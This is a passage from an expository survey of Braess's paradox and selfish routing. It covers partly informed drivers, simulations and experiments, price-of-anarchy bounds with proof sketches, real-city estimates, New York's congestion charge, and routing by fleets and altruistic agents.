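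The slowed routes therefore used to carry all the drivers who lost time, and now carry nobody else. Their total traffic cannot have grown, and the total on the other routes, none of which got slower, cannot have shrunk. This is impossible on parallel roads, because if a set of roads has no more traffic in total, at least one of them has no more than before and is no slower. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that it is also impossible in any linearly independent network. Their argument needs at least one group that does not lose, and Milchtaich's earlier results guarantee one. When several linearly independent networks are joined end to end, a trip's time is the sum of the times in each, so it cannot rise either.

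For the converse, they show that every other network contains at least one of nine small networks, including Braess's and the town with the direct road. Each of the nine can be given travel times that produce the paradox. To extend an example to a larger network, they assume no driver knows any of the added roads.

A computer can quickly check whether a network is safe from the paradox, but few real networks are. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice and that route guidance may make traffic worse. But the theorem shows only that the paradox could occur on an unsafe network under some travel times and some gaps in drivers' knowledge of the roads. It doesn't show how often those conditions occur in real traffic.

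A more encouraging theorem covers the case where only one group is unaware of some roads. If the network is series-parallel, learning the whole network cannot harm that group. In the town example, Group 1 lost time partly because Group 2 was still unaware of some roads.

### Simulated drivers with an app

These models assume that drivers settle at an equilibrium. To test this, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, simulated individual cars on a network shaped like Braess's. Each road is a row of cells that hold one car each, and a car can move only if the next cell is empty. Cars that finish a trip start another, so drivers can learn from experience.

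Some of the simulated drivers compare routes from memory, using their average times over the last 30 trips. Others have an app that counts the cars currently on each road and estimates the travel time as L/(1 − ρ), where L is the number of cells and ρ is the share of them that are full. For a 100-cell road that is half full, the estimate is 200 time steps. All the drivers choose at random a tenth of the time and otherwise ignore small differences between routes.

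With 248 cars and no new road, a trip at equilibrium takes about 764 steps. With the new road, the network has several equilibria, in which trips take about 895 or 978 steps. Bittihn and Schadschneider tried five mixtures of drivers, ranging from all relying on memory to all using the app. In every mixture, trips took longer with the new road than without it, and the average times on the routes in regular use lay between the two equilibrium times. Most drivers kept to the same route when all relied on memory, but about half changed routes on each trip when all had the app.

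The companion article *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) had given all drivers the same kind of information. Drivers who relied on memory reached the equilibrium in all four situations tested. Drivers with the app reached it in light traffic, but in heavier traffic they kept overshooting, so the routes swung between too full and too empty. In one situation, the new road would have shortened trips at equilibrium, but it lengthened them because the app users never reached equilibrium.

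All the simulated drivers know about the new road from the start. The simulations therefore test whether good travel-time estimates prevent Braess's paradox, and in these cases the estimates do not. But the new road causes most of the harm, since drivers without the app suffer from it too.

### Experiments with people

In laboratory experiments, information has sometimes hurt players, sometimes helped them and sometimes made little difference. In *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014), players chose between two congested routes whose conditions varied. Telling them the conditions before they chose increased their travel costs. *Route vs. Segment* (Mak, Gisches and Rapoport, 2015) tested information given during the trip and found that it made no significant difference to the overall pattern of routes. Players without this information switched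 more often, but their switches canceled out.

Whether information helps can also depend on how long people have had it. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2026) had groups of six choose between two routes for 40 rounds at a time. Each player on the first route adds 1 point to the cost of everyone using it, and each player on the second adds 2. Total cost is lowest when four players take the first route and two take the second, which gives everyone a cost of 4 points. Because this split is also the equilibrium, information cannot make the equilibrium worse, and the experiment tests only how well people find it.

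After each round, informed players could see what the other route would have cost them. Uninformed players saw only their own payoff, which included a random amount, so they had to guess how many others had chosen each route. The *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) give these average costs for the first two conditions that each group played:

| | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | All 40 rounds |
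|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Half informed | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Everyone informed | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Informing everyone was significantly worse than informing nobody in the early rounds and significantly better in the late ones. Over all 40 rounds, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Noussair and Qiao's simulations suggest that the early rounds went badly because too many players switched at once to the route that everyone could see had been better last time. With practice, the fully informed groups became the steadiest of the three.

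The late benefit was clear in the 36 groups that played in China. In the 12 American groups, full information lowered the average cost in the last ten rounds only from 4.52 to 4.48, which could easily be chance. Among these American groups, those with three informed players did best throughout.

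## 1999 to 2020: how large the loss from selfish choice can be

In Braess's network with 4,000 drivers, the shortcut lengthens every trip by 23 percent, from 65 minutes to 80. The increase is largest with 4,500 drivers, when trips go from 67.5 minutes to 90, exactly a third longer. If the travel time on each road rises linearly with its traffic, adding a road to a network of any size can't raise total travel time by more than a third. The proof uses the price of anarchy, the ratio that came to 4/3 on Pigou's roads. When a game has several equilibria, the ratio compares the worst of them with the social optimum.

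### The cost of having no coordinator

The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced this ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001. Their field already had ratios for how much worse an algorithm does because it lacks computing power or information about future inputs. The new ratio measured how much worse a group does because nobody coordinates it.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied users who share parallel links, such as cables between two computers, and judged each outcome by the load on the busiest link. Suppose two users each send one unit of data over one of two identical links. If each tosses a coin to pick a link, neither can gain by choosing differently, because the other user is equally likely to be on either link. Half the time both pick the same link, so the busiest link carries 1.5 units on average. A coordinator would give each user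 a separate link, and the busiest link would carry only 1 unit, so the price of anarchy is at least 3/2.

In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) applied the ratio to total travel time in networks of any shape, with very many users who each add a negligible amount of traffic. They proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 when travel time on each link increases linearly with its traffic.

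### Why the limit is 4/3

A short proof uses the approach in Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*. Let xₑ be the traffic on road e at equilibrium and yₑ the traffic at the social optimum. Imagine that every road's travel time is frozen at its equilibrium value. Each driver is already on a quickest route, so no rearrangement of the traffic can lower the total:

Σₑ xₑ·cₑ(xₑ) ≤ Σₑ yₑ·cₑ(xₑ).

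The left side is the social cost of the equilibrium. The right side is the planner's traffic at the frozen times, which differ from the times the planner's drivers would really need. If the travel time is cₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ, the frozen time exceeds the real one by aₑ(xₑ − yₑ), which adds aₑ·yₑ(xₑ − yₑ) to the total for that road. The product yₑ(xₑ − yₑ) is largest when yₑ is half of xₑ, so the added amount is at most aₑxₑ²/4. That is no more than a quarter of the road's total at equilibrium. Adding up all the roads gives

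equilibrium ≤ optimum + ¼ × equilibrium,

and therefore equilibrium ≤ 4/3 × optimum.

Both of Pigou's roads take 1 minute at equilibrium. If travel times stayed fixed at that level, any split of the 1,000 drivers would total 1,000 minutes. The planner's even split actually totals 750 minutes, because each of the 500 drivers on the narrow road saves half a minute. The 250 minutes saved are a quarter of the equilibrium total.

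The argument treats each road separately, so the shape of the network and the number of starting points and destinations make no difference. Pigou's two-road network is already as inefficient as any network with straight-line travel times can be.

### Steeper delays

Travel time on real roads rises more sharply with traffic than a linear formula predicts. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes (x/1000)ᵖ minutes with x drivers on it. All 1,000 drivers still choose it, and each takes 1 minute. But when p is large, the road gets much faster if even a few drivers leave, so a planner can save much more time than in the linear case.

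| p | Drivers the planner leaves on the narrow road | Average trip at the optimum, in minutes | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 577 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 669 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 787 | 0.28 | 3.51 |

The last column equals 1/[1 − p·(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)], which grows without limit as p increases, roughly like p/ln p. Roughgarden proves that these two-road networks are again the worst cases, so the price of anarchy is at most 2.15 in every network whose travel times are polynomials in traffic of degree at most four with no negative coefficients. Transport engineers often use fourth powers to model roads.

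In computer networks, a common formula for the delay on a link with capacity u is 1/(u − x), which rises sharply as the traffic x approaches the capacity. With this formula, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. But if total traffic never exceeds 90 percent of the capacity of the smallest link, the price of anarchy is at most about 2.08.

### Selfish drivers against twice as many directed ones

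Even when the ratio has no limit, Roughgarden and Tardos prove that selfish drivers spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would spend traveling between the same places if a planner chose the best routes for them. This holds whenever travel times change continuously with traffic and never fall as traffic grows.

To see why, let T be the selfish drivers' total travel time. If no road could ever take less time than it takes at their equilibrium, no route would be quicker than the ones they use, so the planner's doubled traffic would need at least 2T. This assumption overstates the time only on roads where the planner sends fewer drivers than the equilibrium does. On each of these roads, it adds at most the equilibrium travel time for each of the planner's drivers, which is less than the road's total at equilibrium. Over the whole network it adds at most T, so the real total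 is at least 2T − T = T.

This also means that a large enough upgrade of every road at once cannot increase total travel time. Suppose a city rebuilds every road so that driving it takes half as long as it used to take with half as many drivers. Selfish drivers on the new roads then spend no more time in total than they would have spent on the old roads if a planner had chosen the best routes for them as a group.

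### When each agent matters

The limit of 4/3 applies to non-atomic games. In an atomic game, switching is less attractive because an agent slows down any road it joins, so worse patterns can be stable. George Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that the price of anarchy in atomic games with straight-line costs is 5/2. Sakos presents the proof for agents who each add one unit of traffic.

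Let xₑ and yₑ now be whole numbers of agents, at the equilibrium and at the optimum. At equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to the route it would have at the optimum. After such a switch, each road on that route would have at most xₑ + 1 users. Adding this up over all agents gives

equilibrium ≤ Σₑ yₑ·cₑ(xₑ + 1) = Σₑ [aₑ·yₑ(xₑ + 1) + bₑyₑ].

The next step needs an inequality that holds for all whole numbers x and y from zero up:

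y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

For y = 1 it reduces to (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0, which fails only for fractions between 1 and 2. Putting the inequality into each term gives

equilibrium ≤ (5/3) × optimum + (1/3) × equilibrium,

so two-thirds of the equilibrium cost is at most 5/3 of the optimum, and the ratio is at most 5/2.

In 2009 Roughgarden turned this pattern into a general method, the smoothness argument. It compares two outcomes of a game by having the agents switch, one at a time, from their choices in the first to their choices in the second, each switching back before the next one moves. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes, the sum of each agent's cost just after its own switch is at most λ times the social cost of the second outcome plus μ times that of the first. Its price of anarchy is then at most λ/(1 − μ). Here λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, while the earlier proof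 for tiny drivers has the same form with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. Because the condition covers all outcomes, not only equilibria, the method also gives limits for agents that learn.

Three firms with six servers are enough to reach a ratio of 5/2. Each firm owns an A server and a B server, and a server takes as many minutes as it has users. A firm can run its job on its own two servers, or on the other two firms' A servers plus the next firm's B server. If all three use their own servers, each needs 1 + 1 = 2 minutes. If all three use the other firms' servers, each A server has two users and each B server has one, so each firm needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. A firm that switched back to its own servers would share the A server with two others and the B server with one, so it would still need 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. No firm gains by switching back alone, even though the total is 15 minutes instead of 6.

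### A limit on the harm from upgrades

These limits compare an equilibrium with an optimum, but they also restrict how much worse an upgrade can make things. Let ρ be the price of anarchy of the game after the upgrade. If the upgrade does not raise the cost of the social optimum, then

new equilibrium ≤ ρ × new optimum ≤ ρ × old optimum ≤ ρ × old equilibrium.

The first step follows from the definition of the price of anarchy. The second holds because a planner can leave a new option unused, and the third because no equilibrium can have less total delay than the optimum. When travel time on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic and each driver is a tiny share of the total, ρ is at most 4/3, so no such upgrade can raise total delay by more than a third.

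Roughgarden and Tardos apply the 4/3 limit to a mechanical version of Braess's paradox that Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz built from strings and springs. A weight hangs from two springs, one above the other, with a taut string joining them. Two slack strings run alongside, one from the support to the lower spring and the other from the upper spring to the weight. When someone cuts the taut string, the slack strings tighten, the springs share the load side by side, and the weight rises. Force corresponds to traffic, length to travel time, and the taut string to the shortcut. The limit implies that however many strings and springs are cut, the distance from the support to the weight cannot shrink below three-quarters of what it was.

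The chain also covers upgrades to the drivers. An app that shows people more routes cannot raise the optimum, and the proof of 4/3 still works when each group of drivers knows only some of the routes. So in the examples with partly informed drivers, total travel time could not have risen by more than a third either. The drivers also don't have to start from an equilibrium, because no traffic pattern has a lower total travel time than the optimum. If an upgrade lets previously careless drivers find their fastest routes exactly, the same limit holds once they reach equilibrium.

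But it applies only to the total, so a small group can lose far more than a third if a much larger group starts using its road.

When each agent is large enough to affect the others, the limit is 2.5 times the old time, but agents may be unlikely to reach it from where they start. Suppose the three firms could at first use only their own servers, and then gained access to one another's. The equilibrium in which each needs 5 minutes would now exist, but the first firm to try the others' servers would need 6 minutes instead of 2, so firms that start from the old arrangement would have no reason to leave it.

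### When the limit fails

Paying for an upgrade can make even the best possible outcome worse. If taxes for the shortcut cost each of the 4,000 drivers the equivalent of 10 minutes, each driver's total rises from 65 minutes to 90, with 80 for the trip and 10 for the tax, an increase of 38 percent. When agents decide for themselves whether to pay for an upgrade, that decision becomes part of the game, and the limits on the loss from selfish routing alone no longer apply.

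The limit can also be much higher when agents differ in how much they delay others. Suppose 20 cars and two trucks share two identical roads, and each car adds 1 second to every trip on its road while each truck adds 100. With one truck and ten cars on each road, every trip takes 110 seconds and nobody can gain by switching. If both trucks used one road and all the cars used the other, each truck would take 200 seconds and each car 20, and the total travel time would fall from 2,420 seconds to 800. *Price of Anarchy with Heterogeneous Latency Functions* (2014) proves that even with straight-line delays, the worst-case ratio is at least (√a + 2)/3 when one class causes a times as much delay as another, so it can grow with the square root of a.

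When delays rise very steeply with traffic, ρ can grow without limit, and so can the harm from new roads. Suppose each narrow road in Braess's network takes almost no time with up to 2,000 drivers but 45 minutes with 4,000. A trip takes about 45 minutes without the shortcut and 90 with it, because everyone then uses both narrow roads. Roughgarden extends this to larger networks, showing that for every number of junctions n there is a network in which closing n/2 − 1 roads divides every driver's travel time by n/2. With 20 junctions, closing nine roads would cut a trip to a tenth of its time. All drivers in these networks share one starting point and one destination. In 2005 Henry Lin, Roughgarden, Tardos and Asher Walkover built networks with two groups of drivers, each with its own starting point and destination, in which the possible harm grows exponentially with the size of the network.

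Finding the harmful roads is hard even when they can lengthen trips by at most a third. In that case, leaving every road open guarantees trips at most 4/3 as long as under the best choice of closures. The course slides *Improving Selfish Routing* (2020) explain that no efficient algorithm can guarantee anything better unless P = NP. The proof starts from the hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way streets has two routes, each between its own pair of points, that never meet, and turns each case of it into a road network. If the two routes exist, some set of closures cuts the trip to 1.5 units of time. Otherwise, the trip takes at least 2 units whichever roads are closed. An efficient algorithm with a guarantee better than 4/3 could tell these cases apart, and so could solve the hard problem.

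### Light traffic and heavy traffic

The price of anarchy reaches its worst case only at a particular amount of traffic. On Pigou's original roads, up to 500 drivers would all take the narrow road even if a planner chose their routes, so the price of anarchy is 1. It rises to 4/3 at 1,000 drivers and then falls. With 10,000 drivers, the total travel time is 10,000 minutes under selfish choice and 9,750 under a planner, a ratio of only 1.03, because nearly everyone takes the wide road in both cases.

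When the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic, selfish drivers minimize a potential equal to total travel time minus half the delay from congestion. In very light traffic, congestion adds almost nothing, so the potential nearly equals total travel time. In very heavy traffic, if every road slows as traffic grows, almost all travel time comes from congestion, so the potential is about half the total. In both cases, the traffic pattern that minimizes the potential nearly minimizes total travel time.

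*When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proves that the ratio tends to 1 at both extremes of traffic for a large class of networks. The proof assumes that travel times grow regularly, meaning that multiplying the traffic by a fixed factor eventually multiplies the travel time by a fixed factor. It also assumes that a single function of this kind describes how the time grows on the best route between the worst-connected pair of places. Finally, each pair's share of the traffic must stay the same as the total changes. Travel times that are sums of powers of the traffic always meet the first two conditions.

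Without regular growth, the result can fail even on three parallel roads. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give two of the roads travel times that oscillate around a power of traffic, with each oscillation longer than the last as traffic grows. The ratio then keeps rising and falling and never reaches 1. This example is a mathematical curiosity more than a description of any real road. *Selfishness need not be bad* (Wu, Möhring and colleagues, 2017) extends the heavy-traffic result to more general congestion games.

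The theorem does not conflict with the limit of 4/3. For any amount of traffic, someone can design a straight-line network with a ratio of 4/3 at that amount, but its ratio will still fall toward 1 as traffic increases further. In a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 528 pairs of starting points and destinations, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues found a ratio of 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. At the median level of 360,000 trips, it was about 1.005.

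A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that traffic flows well, or that it is so bad that no planner could help.

### Estimates for real cities

There are at least three estimates for the Boston area, and they differ widely. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) calculated a ratio of up to 1.30 on the city's main roads. They used a tenth-power delay formula, for which the theoretical limit is 3.51. Their model sends all its traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common, and the ratio peaks at 10,000 vehicles an hour. Similar calculations for one trip each in London and New York gave maximums of 1.24 and 1.28. At a ratio of 1.30, drivers waste 30 percent of the optimal travel time, or 23 percent of the time they actually spend. Youn and colleagues therefore overstate the loss when they write that drivers could waste 30 percent of their travel time.

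In this model, closing 6 of Boston's 246 links would speed up traffic. Youn and colleagues found 7 such links out of 217 in London and 12 out of 319 in New York. With other starting points and destinations, different streets could be harmful, or there could be none.

Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, modeled the whole morning peak in five cities. They estimated where people were going from billions of mobile phone records, then computed the selfish and the optimal traffic patterns. Their average trip times, in minutes, give much lower ratios:

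| | Empty roads | Selfish routing | Social optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 1.08 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 1.08 |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.05 |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 1.07 |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.06 |

Selfish routing accounts for 16 to 28 percent of the time lost to congestion in these cities. The rest comes from the number of cars on the roads and would remain whatever routes drivers took.

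In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) instead inferred the demand for trips and the delay formulas from traffic data for part of the road network of Eastern Massachusetts. Their average ratio was around 1.5. The three studies cover different roads and traffic, and the ratio is sensitive to the delay formula, so none of them gives a definitive value for Boston.

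All three also assume that drivers are at equilibrium. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, working in Singapore, instead used trips recorded by sensors that thousands of students carried to school. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) compared these trips with times from Google's route planner in heavy and light traffic, and put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) replaced this estimate with an upper limit. A central planner cannot make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so the recorded time divided by the empty-road time is at least as large as the price of anarchy. This ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. The figure for cars leaves room for a substantial loss, but it counts all congestion, including the part a central planner could not remove.

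About 94 percent of the students who always used the same means of transport took the same route each day. But the students were not at an exact equilibrium. When grouped with others who made a similar trip at about the same time and by the same means, those who were not the fastest took a median of 4 minutes and 40 seconds longer than the fastest student in their group. Some may have preferred a cheaper or more comfortable route, and others may not have known the quickest one.

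Real ratios stay below the theoretical limits partly because the worst-case networks contain roads that take no time when empty. If Pigou's narrow road took 30 seconds when empty and 1 minute with all 1,000 drivers on it, the ratio would be 8/7, or about 1.14, instead of 4/3. In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) study drivers who consider only routes that would take nearly as little time as the quickest one if the roads were empty. The limit on the price of anarchy then depends on the shape of the network.

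An estimate of the price of anarchy on today's roads also limits how much harm past upgrades can still be doing there, because today's network already includes those upgrades. In Çolak and colleagues' model of Boston, the average trip takes 27.5 minutes and would take 26.2 with the best possible routing. Closing roads or taking away drivers' apps could therefore save at most 1.3 minutes per trip on average, if people made the same trips as before. The estimate doesn't limit the harm the next upgrade could do, because that limit depends on the price of anarchy after the change.

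## 2003 to 2026: tolls, central guidance and fleets with one owner

Selfish drivers lose time because they ignore the delay they cause one another, so the oldest remedy is to charge them for it. On a road where travel time c(x) depends on traffic x, the marginal-cost toll is x·c′(x), the delay an additional driver causes the others, evaluated at the social optimum and expressed in minutes of a driver's time. Each driver's travel time plus tolls then equals the total travel time the trip adds. At the optimum, no other route would add less, so no driver gains by switching and the optimum becomes an equilibrium.

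At the optimum, 500 drivers use Pigou's narrow road, so the toll there is 500/1000 of a minute, or 30 seconds, the same as a private owner would charge. The wide road needs no toll because its travel time never changes. The toll again takes the entire saving, so drivers gain only if they get the revenue back, which is 15 seconds each.

In Braess's network with 4,000 drivers, the same rule leaves drivers worse off unless they get the money back. At the optimum, 500 drivers use the shortcut and each narrow road carries 2,250, so the toll on each narrow road is 22.5 minutes. The average trip falls from 80 minutes to 64.7, but each driver's time and tolls add up to 90 minutes. With linear travel times, the toll on a road equals the part of its travel time that comes from congestion, so the tolls raise each driver's total as much as doubling the number of drivers would. Without tolls, 8,000 drivers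 would also need 90 minutes each. When all drivers share one starting point and one destination, extra traffic never shortens the equilibrium trip, so these tolls cannot help drivers until someone spends the revenue on them.

A toll on the shortcut alone is better for drivers. A toll equivalent to 22.5 minutes produces exactly the same traffic, and each driver's travel time and toll add up to 67.5 minutes. If the toll is 25 minutes or more, nobody uses the shortcut and every trip takes 65 minutes again. But to set this toll, the city has to know which road causes the harm.

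### New York's congestion charge

Most cities with a congestion charge collect a simple fee for driving in the center, as London has since 2003. On January 5, 2025, New York began charging cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times and $2.25 overnight.

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) used Google Maps data in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* to compare New York with a combination of other US cities that stood in for New York without the toll. They found that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 percent. In their first version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, they put the increase at 15 percent after two months. They also found in that version that speeds outside the zone rose by 16 percent on roads where at least 80 percent of cars had been heading into the zone, and by 4 percent on roads where fewer than 20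 percent had.

Most of the drivers who gain from the toll do not pay it. The toll cut about 3 minutes from the average trip to the zone, which had taken 36 minutes. In a later version, Cook and colleagues estimated that drivers of private cars heading for the zone gained only if they valued an hour at more than $153. Far more people make trips that are not tolled, and those trips became slightly faster. If an hour is valued at $40, drivers as a whole gained at least $14.3 million a week, before counting what the city does with the revenue. In *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found that ambulance travel times also fell, by 63 to 70 seconds.

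Estimates of how much traffic the toll removed differ widely. The governor's office put the first-year drop in vehicles entering the zone at 11 percent. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) estimated that traffic on streets inside the zone fell by about 42 percent relative to Manhattan streets north of it. That figure may overstate the drop, because drivers who avoid the toll may move to the northern streets, which widens the gap without reducing total traffic.

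Drivers have not drifted back so far. According to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent below the same period of 2025. Cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, while taxis and app-based cars, which make up more than a third of entries, rose by 2 percent. Yet the city's speed indicator, based on yellow taxis, dropped to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its public records. This comparison can't show how slow the streets would have been without the toll, but the mix of vehicles suggests that the toll does little to deter taxis, which pay only 75 cents a trip, and app-based cars, which pay $1.50. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the scheme is relatively ineffective because it mainly affects private cars, a minority of traffic in the zone. A marginal-cost toll would charge every vehicle for the delay it causes.

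The toll discouraged trips into the zone, and traffic on almost any network moves faster with fewer cars, so none of this is evidence of a Braess-type paradox in New York.

The toll has also survived the Trump administration's attempt to end it, which a federal judge ruled unlawful, and by November 2026 the same administration was offering other cities grants for similar schemes (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*). The government's appeal was still pending at the end of that month (Meyer and Colon, 2026, *MTA Lawyer To Judge*).

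A flat toll only roughly approximates the ideal toll, which would change from minute to minute. In *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026) calculate how much a city loses by charging a flat toll instead. In one of their models, commuters either take public transport or drive over a bridge of limited capacity, where they must queue or cross earlier or later than they would like. The flat toll that raises the most money brings in at least half the revenue of the best changing toll, and at least two-thirds in many realistic cases. As long as public transport is not much less attractive than driving, the total cost to travelers is at most twice the minimum.

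The results for real places are much better than these guarantees. Under conditions that match today's tolls in New York and on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, the best fixed toll raises about 97 percent of the maximum revenue, and total cost is less than 1 percent above the minimum. But the New York model treats all traffic in the zone as one pool, so it leaves out any losses from drivers choosing the wrong routes inside the zone.

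### Directing part of the traffic

A planner who cannot charge drivers may still be able to direct some of them. In Stackelberg routing, the planner first assigns routes to a share of the traffic, and the remaining drivers then choose their own.

A planner who directs only some of the drivers does the most good by sending them down the roads that selfish drivers avoid. Suppose the planner directs 300 of the 1,000 drivers on Pigou's roads. If the planner copies the optimum and splits them evenly, the other 700 still take the narrow road, which then carries 850 drivers, and the total is 872.5 minutes. If all 300 take the wide road instead, the total falls to 790, close to the optimum of 750.

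Roughgarden turned this into a rule for parallel roads. The planner works out the optimal traffic for each road, then fills the roads to those levels with the drivers it directs, starting with the roads that are slowest at the optimum, until it runs out of drivers. If the planner controls a share β of the traffic, total travel time is at most 1/β times the optimum, however steeply delays rise. So directing half the drivers keeps the total within twice the optimum, even where the price of anarchy would otherwise have no limit. Vincenzo Bonifaci, Tobias Harks and Guido Schäfer showed in 2010 that this guarantee does not extend to all networks. On some larger ones, the ratio of total travel time to the optimum grows with the size of the network, whatever routes the planner assigns to its share.

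Directed drivers also have longer trips than the others. In the example, the 300 on the wide road need 60 seconds while everyone else needs 42, so any one of the 300 could save almost 18 seconds by disobeying. A planner therefore needs vehicles that follow orders or drivers who accept a small detour, as in a rerouting trial Google ran in ten cities.

### From one fleet to many

The owner of a fleet has a selfish reason to take some of the delay into account. If a fleet has xᵢ of the x vehicles on a road, sending one more costs it

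c(x) + xᵢ·c′(x),

the vehicle's own time plus the delay to the rest of the fleet. An independent driver leaves out the second term, while a planner would count x·c′(x). A fleet that carries all the traffic has xᵢ = x, so it reaches the social optimum without any toll. Each of n equal fleets counts only one nth of the delay it causes.

On Pigou's roads, n equal fleets put 1,000·n/(n + 1) vehicles on the narrow road. In Braess's network with the shortcut open, they put 4,500·n/(n + 1) on each narrow road, up to the full 4,000. The average trips are:

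| Equal fleets | Pigou's roads, in seconds | Braess's network with the shortcut, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 64.7 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 50.4 | 73.8 |
| 8 | 54.1 | 80.0 |
| Independent drivers | 60.0 | 80.0 |

Without the shortcut, the average trip in Braess's network takes 65 minutes regardless of the number of fleets. The shortcut therefore shortens the average trip slightly for a single fleet but lengthens it when two fleets compete. With eight fleets, it lengthens the trip as much as it does with 4,000 independent drivers, even though each fleet still takes into account an eighth of the delay it causes.

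The pattern the table suggests, that fewer and larger fleets are better, holds only while the fleets are alike. Suppose three equal fleets share Pigou's roads and two of them merge. If the third fleet kept its vehicles where they were, the merged fleet would cut its average trip from 48.8 seconds to 47.3 by moving more vehicles to the wide road. But the third fleet responds by sending all its vehicles down the narrow road to use the space this frees. Its average falls to 40 seconds, while the merged fleet's rises to 50. The merger is a Braess-type paradox for the two fleets that merged, although the average over all vehicles improves to 46.7 seconds.

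In 2009, Roberto Cominetti, José Correa and Nicolás Stier-Moses studied such competition between large carriers. They found cases where carriers lose by combining, and others where a few large carriers waste more time in total than independent drivers would. They also proved that the total is no higher than with independent drivers if the carriers are all the same size and make the same trips.

Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler (2006), in *The effect of collusion in congestion games*, had already shown that coalitions can raise the social cost. For example, suppose 1,000 taxis can use either a bypass, which takes 20 + x/100 minutes when x vehicles use it, or a main road, which takes T/100 minutes when T vehicles use it. Another 3,000 drivers can use only the main road. If the taxis choose independently, they all take the bypass, and every trip takes 30 minutes.

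Now one company takes over all the taxis. Taxis on the bypass delay only one another, but most of the delay they cause on the main road falls on other drivers, so the company moves 250 taxis to the main road. The main road then takes 32.5 minutes and the bypass takes 27.5. The average taxi trip falls to 28.75 minutes, but the other 3,000 drivers each lose 2.5 minutes, and total travel time rises by about 5 percent.

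There is a limit to such losses. Roughgarden and Florian Schoppmann proved in 2011 that with straight-line travel times, the price of anarchy for competing fleets is 3/2, compared with 4/3 for tiny independent drivers. To see why it is no higher, let xₑ and yₑ be the traffic on road e at equilibrium and at the optimum, and let the travel time be aₑx + bₑ. At equilibrium, no fleet can gain by shifting slightly toward its part of the optimal pattern. Adding this up over all fleets gives

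equilibrium ≤ Σₑ [yₑ·cₑ(xₑ) + aₑyₑ²/4].

The first term also appears in the proof of 4/3, and the second arises because fleets count part of their own delay. Since xy + y²/4 is never more than y² + x²/3,

equilibrium ≤ optimum + ⅓ × equilibrium,

and the ratio is at most 3/2.

This argument uses only small shifts in traffic, so it covers learning agents less broadly than Roughgarden's smoothness argument. *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (2017) gives a different condition, under which a limit also holds for a wider class of outcomes that learning can produce.

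### When agents care about everyone

If ignoring other people's delay is the problem, agents that care about it should do better. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, model an agent that minimizes (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the social cost. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it cares only about the total. Yet in atomic games with straight-line costs, the price of anarchy is

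(5 + 4α)/(2 + α),

which rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for complete altruists. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, first proved this result.

The example of three firms with six servers shows how altruism can backfire. As before, each firm can use its own A and B servers, or the other two firms' A servers and the next firm's B server. An A server takes 1 minute per user, but a B server now takes half a minute per user. If all three firms use their own servers, each needs 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 minutes. If all three use the others' servers, each needs 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5 minutes.

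If one firm leaves the bad arrangement and goes back to its own servers, it needs 3 + 1 = 4 minutes, which saves it half a minute. One of the other firms loses half a minute, so the total stays the same. A selfish firm switches anyway, the other two then gain by following, and all three end up at 1.5 minutes. A completely altruistic firm has no reason to move first because the total wouldn't improve, so altruistic firms can stay stuck at three times the optimal total time.

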